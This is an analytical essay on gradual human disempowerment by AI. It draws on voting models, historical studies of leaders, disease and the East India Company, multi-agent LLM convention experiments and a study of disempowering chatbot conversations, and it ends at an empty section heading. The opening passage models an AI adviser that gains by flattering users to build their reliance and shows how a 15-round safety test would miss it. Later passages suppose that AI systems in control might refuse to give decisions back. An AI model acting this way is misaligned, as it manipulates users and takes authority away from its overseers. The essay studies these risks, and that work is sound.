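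In one example, a flattering message closes 1 per cent of the gap to full reliance. The adviser loses 0.1 units of approval immediately and gains 0.01 in each later round, and it values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If it flatters in the first round of a 15-round session, the later gains are worth about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss, so it has no incentive to flatter. In a 16-round session, they are worth about 0.102, so it does have an incentive. A 15-round safety test would therefore miss the problem. Oberman finds that short sessions can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance, and that a fixed cap on reliance limits the channel loss. But neither measure reverses lasting changes the adviser has already caused.

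Oberman's guarantees cover one relationship at a time, but his idea of reliance can be combined with the council. Suppose all nine members are human, and each independently follows the same AI's advice on half of the votes. In about three out of four votes, at least four members are following the advice, so the others can't pass anything by themselves. In about one out of four, at least six are following it, so the advice alone decides the result.

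Even slight reliance can matter when many people consult the same system. If 5 per cent of voters would have split evenly between two candidates but instead all follow the same advice, the margin shifts by five percentage points. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few AI models might in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. But an expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) feared that the influence might belong to the models' owners, in which case humans would still be in charge.

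### Indicators to track

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track human influence for years, because in gradual disempowerment no single change looks catastrophic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also suggests long-term tracking, but says researchers first need a framework that clearly defines what to look for. Some indicators are already available, though each can mislead.

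It is easy to count how often people override AI advice, but harder to tell why. They may rarely override it because the advice is good, because they don't check it, or because the AI has learned to recommend whatever they will approve. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects only those 100 has an override rate of 1 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random has the same rate but will catch only about one mistake. An organisation could tell the two reviewers apart by slipping in recommendations it knows to be wrong.

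The time people have to decide is another indicator. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports that an AI system cut the time needed to prepare decisions about injecting water into oil reservoirs from 40 hours to two. The engineers may have lost some control if they had spent part of the 38 hours saved comparing alternatives, but not if the system only took over tedious arithmetic.

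Extra time doesn't prove that people are thinking harder either. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered about four matters per meeting in 2025, down from nine in 2019, and the fund takes this as a sign of deeper consideration. But 16 of the 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, compared with four of ten in 2019.

The breadth of an AI system's authority is harder to measure, because official records are incomplete. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* cites a Nasdaq survey in which only 8 per cent of directors and executives said their board used an approved AI tool. By some accounts, though, about two-thirds of directors use AI in their role. Counting decisions also ignores their importance. Samruk-Kazyna wants up to 70 per cent of decisions in its companies to have AI support within two years, but that figure would count a corrected spelling mistake and advice to sell a refinery equally.

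An AI system can also gain authority without taking on any new tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes a hypothetical city whose AI platform coordinates traffic, energy and budgets. After an update lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives, it manages the same services but has much more influence over what they are for.

Legal responsibility is a poor substitute for any of these indicators, because shareholders can sue directors over a decision that someone or something else may have shaped. Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* explains that directors in Delaware remain responsible for exercising independent judgement even when they use AI analysis.

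Perhaps the most important indicator is whether people could take decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement. Boudreaux gives three reasons they might lose that ability: AI systems in control might not agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

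An organisation could run a drill in which staff work without AI for a week. But the drill might succeed only because the present staff trained before AI arrived. Success would also be weak evidence of what would happen if every organisation had to do the same at once and compete for the same few experts.

The loss of skills could also speed up suddenly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society where good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn, and very accurate AI gives them less reason to do so. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off. Shared knowledge can also have a tipping point, according to the MIT Stone Center. A society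 near that point might pass its drills for years and then quickly start to fail them.

### Dividing the credit

Measuring who decides is hardest when human and AI contributions are both necessary. In the council with five people and four AI systems, no motion passes without at least one AI vote and at least two human votes. If we judge each side by what would happen without it, each gets all the credit for every motion passed, which adds up to 200 per cent.

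Cooperative game theory, which studies how partners might divide what they achieve together, offers a way to make the shares add up to 100. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) suggested using it for coalitions of AI models that have to share a payment. In the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method, members join a coalition in random order, and the one whose arrival makes the coalition decisive gets the credit. Each member's share is their average credit over all possible orders.

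If all nine council members act separately, each gets a ninth of the credit, so the five people together get about 56 per cent. If the four AI members are copies of one model and always vote together, the people's share falls to 33 per cent. If the people always vote together and the AI members don't, it rises to 80 per cent. If both sides vote as blocs, each gets half. People's influence therefore depends heavily on how well each side coordinates, even when the number of seats stays the same.

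Shapley's method has a serious weakness here, because it counts formal powers that nobody uses. British laws need the agreement of both Parliament and the monarch. If we treat these as two participants, the method gives each half the credit for every law, even though royal assent is only a formality. A person who must sign off an AI system's decisions, and always does, would get the same undeserved credit.

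The causal test of displacement, based on whose goals make the difference, is more informative. If Parliament wanted different laws, Britain would get them, whereas a change in the monarch's opinions would normally have no effect. The same test helps when a decision-making body has AI members. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AI systems, each trained to represent one citizen. If they did this faithfully, AIs would cast every vote but people's wishes would decide the result. In a council of nine people who always followed one AI's advice, the AI's goals would decide the result even though people cast the votes.

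*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems themselves. It treats a deployed system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, so that researchers can check whether the public collectively controls the system.

Even this test may not produce fixed shares of influence. Suppose an AI drafts ten plans for a city and the residents choose one. A change in the residents' wishes could transform the city if the plans are very different, but would change very little if they are nearly identical. The residents' influence therefore depends on what the AI does, and no percentage describes their contribution separately from the AI's.

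Researchers can measure whether humans or AI systems have more influence under a particular arrangement. A retailer with a hundred shops could give the human managers a new aim in some shops, give the AI system the same aim in others, and see which shops changed more. Nobody can run such an experiment on a country's whole history, so the evidence there has to come from events that happened to remove or change one contributor while leaving the others in place.

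## What the historical record shows about leaders, germs, companies and states

A leader's death from a heart attack gives historians something close to an experiment, because the country's people, resources and neighbours stay the same while its leader suddenly changes. If Engels was right that another man would have filled Napoleon's role, the change of leader should make little difference.

### Leaders who died by chance

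In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether economic growth changed when a national leader died in office from natural causes or an accident. They looked for such deaths among the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Most of these leaders died of illnesses such as heart disease and cancer, several died in air crashes, and a prime minister of Sri Lanka died after being thrown from a horse. Jones and Olken left out assassinations because assassins may strike when a country is already in trouble. For the 57 deaths with usable growth figures, they compared growth in the five years before and the five years after.

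Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The rises and falls in growth after the deaths cancelled out on average, as they would if good and bad leaders were equally likely to die. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because chance alone would produce a pattern this strong between two and six times in a hundred, depending on the test.

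The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Even among autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects only in countries without political parties. In Mozambique, one of their more dramatic examples, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the country's insurgents, and the economy grew by 2.4 per cent a year. The Cold War also ended soon afterwards, so Mozambique proves little by itself.

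Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested whether leaders matter using a method that doesn't rely on leaders' deaths. Good years tend to come in runs, so whoever is in office during a boom looks talented, a problem that affects most praise and blame of leaders. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in cities' employment. They therefore tested whether leaders' real terms fit the economic record better than shuffled ones do.

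For national leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real terms did fit better. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, which again implies that a leader one standard deviation above average raises growth by about 1.5 points. They found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies. American governors affected state revenue and property crime but not incomes or employment. They detected no effect of mayors on anything they measured, and found little sign that chief executives affected their firms' performance.

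When a study finds that changing leaders has no effect, the reason may be that leaders have little power or that they are all much alike. Berry and Fowler point out that elections or careful hiring might produce leaders of similar quality, in which case replacing one with a random member of the public could still be disastrous. How much an AI chief executive would change a company might therefore depend on how much it differed from the usual candidates.

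In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) question the contrast between autocracies and democracies. They found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a statistically significant effect on growth than leaders in democracies. They also found that few individual leaders had such an effect, and that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless for judging that leader's contribution. So leaders can matter in general, but nobody can say with much confidence which ones did, although Carlyle thought he could.

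### Assassins who missed

After Abraham Lincoln's murder, Benjamin Disraeli said that assassination had never changed the history of the world. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) tested this by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Attempts aren't random, but their results often depend on luck. In 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders.

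Jones and Olken found 298 reported assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison used the 251 cases in which the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb. If an autocrat died rather than survived, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year, and later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow legal procedures. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to either outcome.

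These results contradict Disraeli, but they don't show that people can steer history by assassination. About three-quarters of the attempts failed, and there is some evidence that failed attempts made democracy slightly less likely. Jones and Olken conclude that an attempt mostly makes a country's future more uncertain and, on average, doesn't move it far in any one direction.

They also found that whether an assassin succeeded made no difference to whether a new war began. They note that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have started even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. But he was heir to the throne, not the ruler, so he isn't in their data, and an average over hundreds of attempts is poor evidence about the most extreme case. If a few exceptional events have most of the influence on history, a study of typical events could easily miss that influence.

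### From years to centuries

Even a large effect on growth can fade. Suppose a good leader adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, which makes the country about 16 per cent richer than it would have been. If growth then returns to normal and the country loses 2 per cent of its remaining advantage each year, the advantage will be about 2 per cent after a century. The assassination study has some evidence of fading too. Ten years after an attempt, autocracies whose ruler had died were still 19 percentage points more likely to have become democracies than those whose ruler had survived, but after twenty years the gap was much smaller.

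Conversely, a study of growth over five years might find the founder of a lasting religion unimportant. So these studies refute the claim that leaders make no difference, but they can't test Engels's claim that economic conditions prevail over centuries, or show whether any leader set later events on a lasting course.

The best evidence over a longer period comes from royal inbreeding. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs of 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and royal families kept marrying relatives without knowing that this tended to make their children less able. Charles II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, but his family had intermarried for so long that he was as inbred as a child of siblings. Ottinger and Voigtländer could therefore treat the differences in ability caused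 by inbreeding as nearly random.

They estimate that a monarch one standard deviation abler than average expanded the state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent. Where parliaments and other institutions seriously limited royal power, ability made almost no difference. As an illustration, they calculate that Spain would have gained 58 per cent more territory in Europe between 1500 and 1790 if its monarchs had been as little inbred as Prussia's, whereas it lost 7 per cent. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because it compounds the effect of one reign over twelve, and Spain's neighbours would surely have reacted long before the twelfth. But borders often outlast the ruler who moved them by generations, so one monarch's ability could have had lasting effects.

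Inbred monarchs also show that leaders can be influential without being great. ACOUP's *Gap Week* (2026), a history blog post, objects to Carlyle on the grounds that very incompetent leaders have often shaped events too. The post recommends an essay about the German Kaiser before the First World War. One reader replied that having a Kaiser at all mattered most, because a hereditary monarchy was bound to produce a foolish one eventually. That explains well why Germany was at risk, but not why the foolish one ruled in 1914 instead of 1820. The same reasoning suggests that whether any AI system gets unchecked authority could matter more than which system gets it first.

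### Inventions with several inventors

Inventions provide better evidence that people are replaceable, because someone else sometimes makes the same invention while the original inventor is still working on it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the same patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn concluded that once a culture has the knowledge an invention requires, someone will make it.

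The list can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated the missing cases with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. About 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. Price thought this pattern fitted the record of multiple discoveries fairly well.

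If so, multiple discovery is common, yet most discoveries depend on one person. Of the 632 apples that somebody reaches, 58 per cent are reached by only one picker and would otherwise have stayed on the tree. The next group could still pick them, however, so removing a discoverer usually delays the discovery rather than preventing it.

A delay in a discovery can matter a great deal. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without realising it, and scientists recognised nuclear fission only at the end of 1938. Individual physicists were replaceable in the sense that somebody would have discovered fission eventually. But if Fermi had understood his results, governments might have had four more years to develop nuclear weapons before the Second World War.

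Multiple discovery is also much more likely when a problem has only one right answer. Newton and Leibniz used different notation but had to agree about the area under a curve. Two people who independently wrote constitutions for the same country would probably design very different governments.

### Farming, iron and cavalry

Over thousands of years, individual leaders and inventors may matter less than the conditions that many societies shared. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which conditions made human societies larger and more complex. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence about past societies, coded as numbers and categories. Scholars had proposed many causes, including the need for public services, class struggle and war. Turchin and colleagues represented these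 theories with 17 possible predictors and tested more than 100,000 combinations of them in a model of how societies change over time.

The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology. Turchin and colleagues single out iron weapons and cavalry, which spread in the first millennium BCE. A plausible explanation is that good harvests could feed officials and soldiers, while dangerous neighbours gave societies a reason to unite, since they might otherwise be conquered.

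The measurements are necessarily crude. As Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains, the study measures farming by the tonnes of the main starchy crop produced per hectare each year. It uses the variety and sophistication of a society's weapons as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. But a large, rich state can afford more kinds of weapon even when it is at peace, so some of the apparent effect of war may be an effect of wealth. Anyone who tries 100,000 combinations will also find some that fit well by chance, so it is important to check the result against other data.

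Other data are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, covers eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat. A later analysis by many of the same researchers, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, also points to warfare and the resources to support it, but it uses Seshat too.

An earlier paper that used this databank, published in *Nature* in 2019, argued that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies became complex. Beheim and co-authors (2019) showed that the researchers had treated missing information about such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. These entries made up 61 per cent of the data on this belief. After a minimal correction for the fact that beliefs usually predate the first surviving record of them, belief in these gods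 appeared before societies became complex. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021.

Historians also complained that research assistants had done too much of the coding and that the team had pasted the same entries into several records. The Seshat team defended its data in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2020). The result about farming and weapons is probably more reliable than the one about gods, because beliefs leave fewer physical traces. I would still treat it as a well-supported hypothesis until someone confirms it with independently collected data.

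If the model is right, competition and technology explain much of the growth of states, although no one planned it. Assadi's account of the spread of farming would lead one to expect this. The model has no variable for leaders, so it can't show that they were unimportant. People also invented the weapons, bred the horses and fought the wars. The study counts against the idea that people steered the growth of states, but it doesn't identify a non-human agent that drove it instead.

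### Mosquitoes and empires

Disease is a much clearer case of a non-human cause. The historian J. R. McNeill argues in *Mosquito Empires* (2010) that yellow fever and malaria greatly affected who ruled the Caribbean and the lands around it from the seventeenth to the early twentieth century.

Slave ships brought the yellow fever virus and the mosquito that carries it from Africa. The mosquito thrived on sugar plantations, where it bred in rainwater that collected in the huge numbers of clay pots used to drain syrup from sugar when they stood empty. People who survive yellow fever are immune for life, and those who grew up in the region had usually caught it as children, when it tends to be milder. Soldiers newly arrived from Europe had no immunity and died in enormous numbers.

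At first this protected Spain, which already held the main ports. Spanish fortifications only had to hold out until fever left the besiegers too weak to continue. In 1741 a very large British force attacked Cartagena, in what is now Colombia. Disease killed far more of the attackers than the Spanish did, and the British withdrew. Suppose 12,000 attackers faced 4,000 immune defenders, and fever killed 15 per cent of the remaining attackers each week. After seven weeks the attackers would be the smaller army, even without any fighting. But fever didn't always save the defenders. The British captured Havana in 1762, though they lost thousands of men to disease soon afterwards.

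Later the same immunity helped revolutionaries who had grown up in the Americas. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to restore French control of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people had freed themselves. The revolutionary leader Toussaint Louverture wrote to one of his generals that the rainy season would rid them of their enemies. Yellow fever killed most of the French soldiers, including their commander. France lost the colony, and Napoleon sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803.

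McNeill doesn't claim that mosquitoes alone decided these wars. The Haitians fought well, and a new war with Britain made it hard for France to send more men. But the disease seems to have made a very large difference. Without it, Britain might have taken much of Spain's empire, and France might have kept a base for expanding in North America.

Mosquitoes are agents in the broad sense, since they detect people's breath and heat and fly towards them. But they have no more foresight than the plague bacterium did, and their effect on Louisiana's future was accidental. Louverture couldn't control the fever, but he knew roughly when it would come and planned around it, so a human being used a non-human cause to help direct events.

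People later ended the mosquitoes' influence once they learned how yellow fever spread. The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed in 1881 that mosquitoes carried the disease, and an American army commission confirmed it in 1900. Within about a year, the army had almost eliminated yellow fever from Havana, largely by removing or covering standing water.

### Do such causes have agency?

Some scholars would say the mosquitoes had agency in these wars, and others think this is a serious mistake. The French sociologist Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to a situation is an actor. One of his examples is a speed bump, which slows drivers as a police officer would. In his history of Louis Pasteur's campaign against disease, microbes are actors along with farmers and doctors.

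The political theorist Timothy Mitchell took a similar approach in "Can the Mosquito Speak?", a chapter of *Rule of Experts* (2002) that discusses the malaria epidemic that struck southern Egypt in 1942. War had disrupted supplies of fertiliser and food, irrigation works had given mosquitoes places to breed, and sugar estates had changed how people lived and what they ate. Mitchell argues that no single one of these causes explains the disaster, and that historians are wrong to start from human plans and treat everything else as material for them. He also argues that experts' knowledge and power came partly from encounters with forces like these.

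In a 2005 article, "The Agency of Nature or the Nature of Agency?", the historian Linda Nash suggests that historians should rethink human agency instead of giving nature a human kind of agency. People form their intentions in response to their surroundings, rather than forming them in isolation and then imposing them on the world. For example, a farmer may decide to drain a field because it keeps flooding. The farmer makes the plan, but wouldn't have thought of it if the field had stayed dry.

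The anthropologist Alf Hornborg gives the opposing view in the title of a 2017 article, "Artifacts have consequences, not agency". He thinks agency requires purposes, which objects lack. Andreas Malm, a historian of fossil fuels, adds a political objection in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018). If coal, steam engines and mill owners are all actors, it is harder to hold the mill owners responsible for burning the coal.

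Much of this dispute goes away if we distinguish influencing events from steering them. Speed bumps and microbes do make a difference, as Latour says, but they have no purposes, as Hornborg says. Nash's point still holds because it concerns where human purposes come from. It applies strongly to AI, since people who ask an AI system for advice may form their goals during the conversation.

Malm's objection also matters more with AI. A company that blames its software for a bad decision may be avoiding responsibility, and calling the software an agent could make that easier. But unlike coal, some AI systems pursue objectives in ways their makers didn't choose. A court could accept that and still hold the company liable, just as owners can be liable for what their dogs do.

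### Companies and states as artificial agents

If agency requires purposes, companies and states are better candidates than microbes. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* traces the comparison between societies and living things through Plato's *Republic* and Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which describes the state as an artificial man. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and corporations really are artificial agents, and that people have lived with them for centuries. They make decisions, own property, take on debt and can outlive the people who work for them, but they have no feelings. Runciman thinks that people who fear being ruled by machines should notice how much power they have already handed over to states and corporations.

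The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more exact argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent must represent the world, have goals, and be able to act on those goals based on that representation. A group can meet these conditions, and its views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open an office in a port only if the port is safe and trade there would be profitable.

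| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Open an office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three directors is consistent, but one majority believes the port is safe, another believes it is profitable, and a third votes against opening the office. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can avoid such contradictions in every case. To act consistently, the company must sometimes let one answer override another. It might open the office because the port passed both tests, even though two of the three directors oppose it. The company's decision would then depend on its procedure as well as what its members want.

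This argument persuades me that you can't always infer a company's decisions from its members' opinions. But it doesn't show that companies are independent of people, because the directors could change the procedure or vote to close the office.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the most extreme example of a company driving history. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of roughly 200,000 men. Its founders did not live to see this, and there is no sign that they intended it.

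The East India Company's directors in London often opposed conquest, because wars were expensive and they wanted profits. But a letter took about six months to reach Bengal, so their employees there had a lot of freedom. In 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after conspiring with some of the ruler's own bankers and nobles, and made a fortune from it. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. When famine struck a few years later, the company went on collecting taxes while millions died, though estimates vary widely.

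One could describe all this without mentioning a group agent, because a company acts only through people. Clive wanted money and glory, the bankers wanted a different ruler, and shareholders wanted dividends. This is the standard objection to Runciman's view.

Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson developed a good reply. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one molecule may have broken the first bond in the glass. But if that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done it, so the boiling explains the crack better than the molecule does. Similarly, the company rewarded employees who brought in revenue and had other ambitious men ready to take their places, so if Clive had died young, someone else might have conquered Bengal.

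Clive's substitute might have been French. France's East India company was also fighting for territory and allies in India. So the English company may have been replaceable too, and the best explanation could be the competition between armed trading companies. A historian who keeps asking what would have happened without each driver can move from Clive to the company and then to that competition, and each step makes the previous driver look less important.

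People did regain control over the East India Company, but slowly. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it in 1773. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. In 1857 most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army mutinied, and in 1858, 85 years after the first major act of regulation, the British government took over its territories. Indians gained little freedom from this because they were still under foreign rule.

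### If AI does the acting

The company's dependence on people limited it. Its employees pursued their own interests, its directors couldn't supervise them, and its soldiers could refuse to fight. A modern company that used AI systems for all this work could send instructions instantly, and it would have no clerks to trade on the side or soldiers to mutiny.

That could make a company a more unified agent and give its owners more control over it than the directors in London ever had. But an AI manager might have its own aims, as Clive did. If a company appointed the same AI to every post, thousands of copies would share any unwanted aim, whereas the East India Company's employees competed with and informed on one another.

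AI would weaken the objection that companies act only through people. At present, if everyone in a company wanted something different, the company would soon do something different, so I would still count states and companies as part of human influence, even if List and Pettit are right that they are agents. If AI systems did all the work and owned the shares, every human could change their mind without changing what the company did. The company would then be fully a non-human agent, though its name and legal status might not change.

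### Applying the record to AI

The studies of leaders suggest that AI systems would matter most in posts with few checks, and that parliaments, parties and courts could greatly reduce any one system's effect. But these studies cover only the range of ability and motives of human rulers. They also treat leaders in different countries as largely independent. If fifty governments relied on the same model, its mistakes would not average out as those of fifty presidents might.

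Multiple discovery suggests that one company's restraint would delay a technology but not prevent it. We can't infer from it how long the delay would be, or whether the systems that eventually appeared would have the same goals. The Seshat analysis makes it more plausible that competition spreads powerful technologies whether or not anyone wants the result. But the Seshat databank includes no society that could compete without people to farm and fight.

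Yellow fever shows that something non-human can change the fate of empires, and that people can win and lose wars while having less influence on history than they suppose. It is poor evidence about AI takeover, because the virus couldn't plan or respond to a plan. The East India Company could do both, so it is a closer comparison to AI. Its history gives some grounds for hope, since Parliament eventually controlled it even though it had its own army. But the company needed loans and relied on soldiers who could rebel, whereas a fully automated organisation might not need loans or human soldiers.

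## What experiments and deployed AI systems show

An organisation run entirely by AI would need systems that can coordinate without anyone telling them how. Researchers have tested whether artificial agents can develop shared behaviour by themselves, though in settings much simpler than a company or an army.

### Societies of artificial agents

In *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, Monasterio Astobiza (2025) simulated four types of agent. Cooperators sustain the group, defectors pursue their own gain, free riders exploit others' efforts, and super-reciprocators amplify cooperation. The simulation varied conditions such as crowding and resource supply, and tracked 12 measures, including how far the agents' behaviour converged. Sparse populations tended to reach a strong consensus, while crowded ones fragmented and competed. Cooperation lasted only when resources were above a certain threshold.

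The size of this artificial society is unclear. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, the author's account for general readers, describes 157,000 agents, but the paper's abstract gives 157,097 as the number of iterations. A hundred agents could go through that many iterations, so the population may have been far smaller.

The simulation can't support the account's conclusion that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at aligning with one another, because none of the four agent types represents a human. Alignment also stayed between 0.28 and 0.37, so the simulation barely tested high alignment. The agents followed rules, and their behaviour did not amount to "sophisticated decision-making", even according to the abstract. The results do illustrate Simon's point about the ant, since similar agents produced consensus or conflict depending on their surroundings.

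Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built their agents from language models instead of simple rules. In their main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

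In early games, two agents guessing among ten letters mostly failed to match. Then one letter began to spread. With three of the four models tested, the whole group shared a convention by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. The researchers rewarded matching, so the agents didn't invent the aim of agreeing with a partner, but no human or AI chose which letter the group would settle on.

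Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference among them before their first game. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. A new agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose each letter about half the time. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore turned up in more successful games, which led more agents to choose it. Testing the agents one at a time before they interacted would have revealed no bias. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), weak individual biases can also determine what large groups of people agree on. The paper treats AI as a distinct cultural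 and social technology.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 per cent, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. So a person who controlled a few agents might be able to redirect one population of AI systems and have no effect on another, and would have to experiment to find out which was which.

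A game about letters is very far from a society, partly because agents give up nothing by adopting a letter, whereas a new property rule makes some people richer and others poorer. The agents in each group were copies of a single model, met at random, and could not form alliances or own anything. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* calls the populations small and the setting theoretical, and mentions wider concerns about whether simulated populations represent real ones. The concerns about representation matter less here, because Ashery and colleagues were studying AI agents themselves rather than using them as stand-ins for people. Their experiments are good evidence that AI agents can create group habits that nobody designed. But the experiments included no people, so they don't show whether such habits would last among people who wanted something different.

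### What people hand over to chatbots

Agreements among AI systems would not affect history if people ignored them. Records of real conversations give some idea of how readily people defer to AI.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers used AI models to rate the potential of each conversation to disempower the user in three ways:

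- Reality distortion, where the user may come to believe something false, for example because the chatbot confirms a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over actions that should express their own values, such as writing a message to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the study's four authors, puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each category. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. A service with 100 million conversations a day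 would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. They found no such signs for value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

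The ratings are also fairly rough. They fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Someone who rated everything "mild" would also be within one level unless the human chose "severe".

Most users asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and accepted them with little resistance. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily ceding their agency and Claude going along. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Approval fell below normal when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs.

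These findings fit the argument about delegation much better than the one about seizure. They also count against relying on customers to notice and punish a loss of influence, because some customers seem to like it. The researchers tried selecting answers with a preference model, a common part of training that predicts which answers people would prefer. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so such training may do little to solve the problem.

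In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That might mean people are growing more dependent on AI. But better models also make fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, which could leave emotional conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

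Most of the worrying conversations were about private life. If a thousand people let a chatbot write their break-up messages, their lives may change a great deal without changing the course of history. It would matter far more if ministers and executives deferred to AI in the same way, but a sample of consumer conversations can't show whether they do. The study also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need the skill to understand their situation or act on their values. Officials who had forgotten how to run their ministry might therefore not count as disempowered, as long as the AI's advice was accurate and matched what they wanted.

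### Writing code and releasing software

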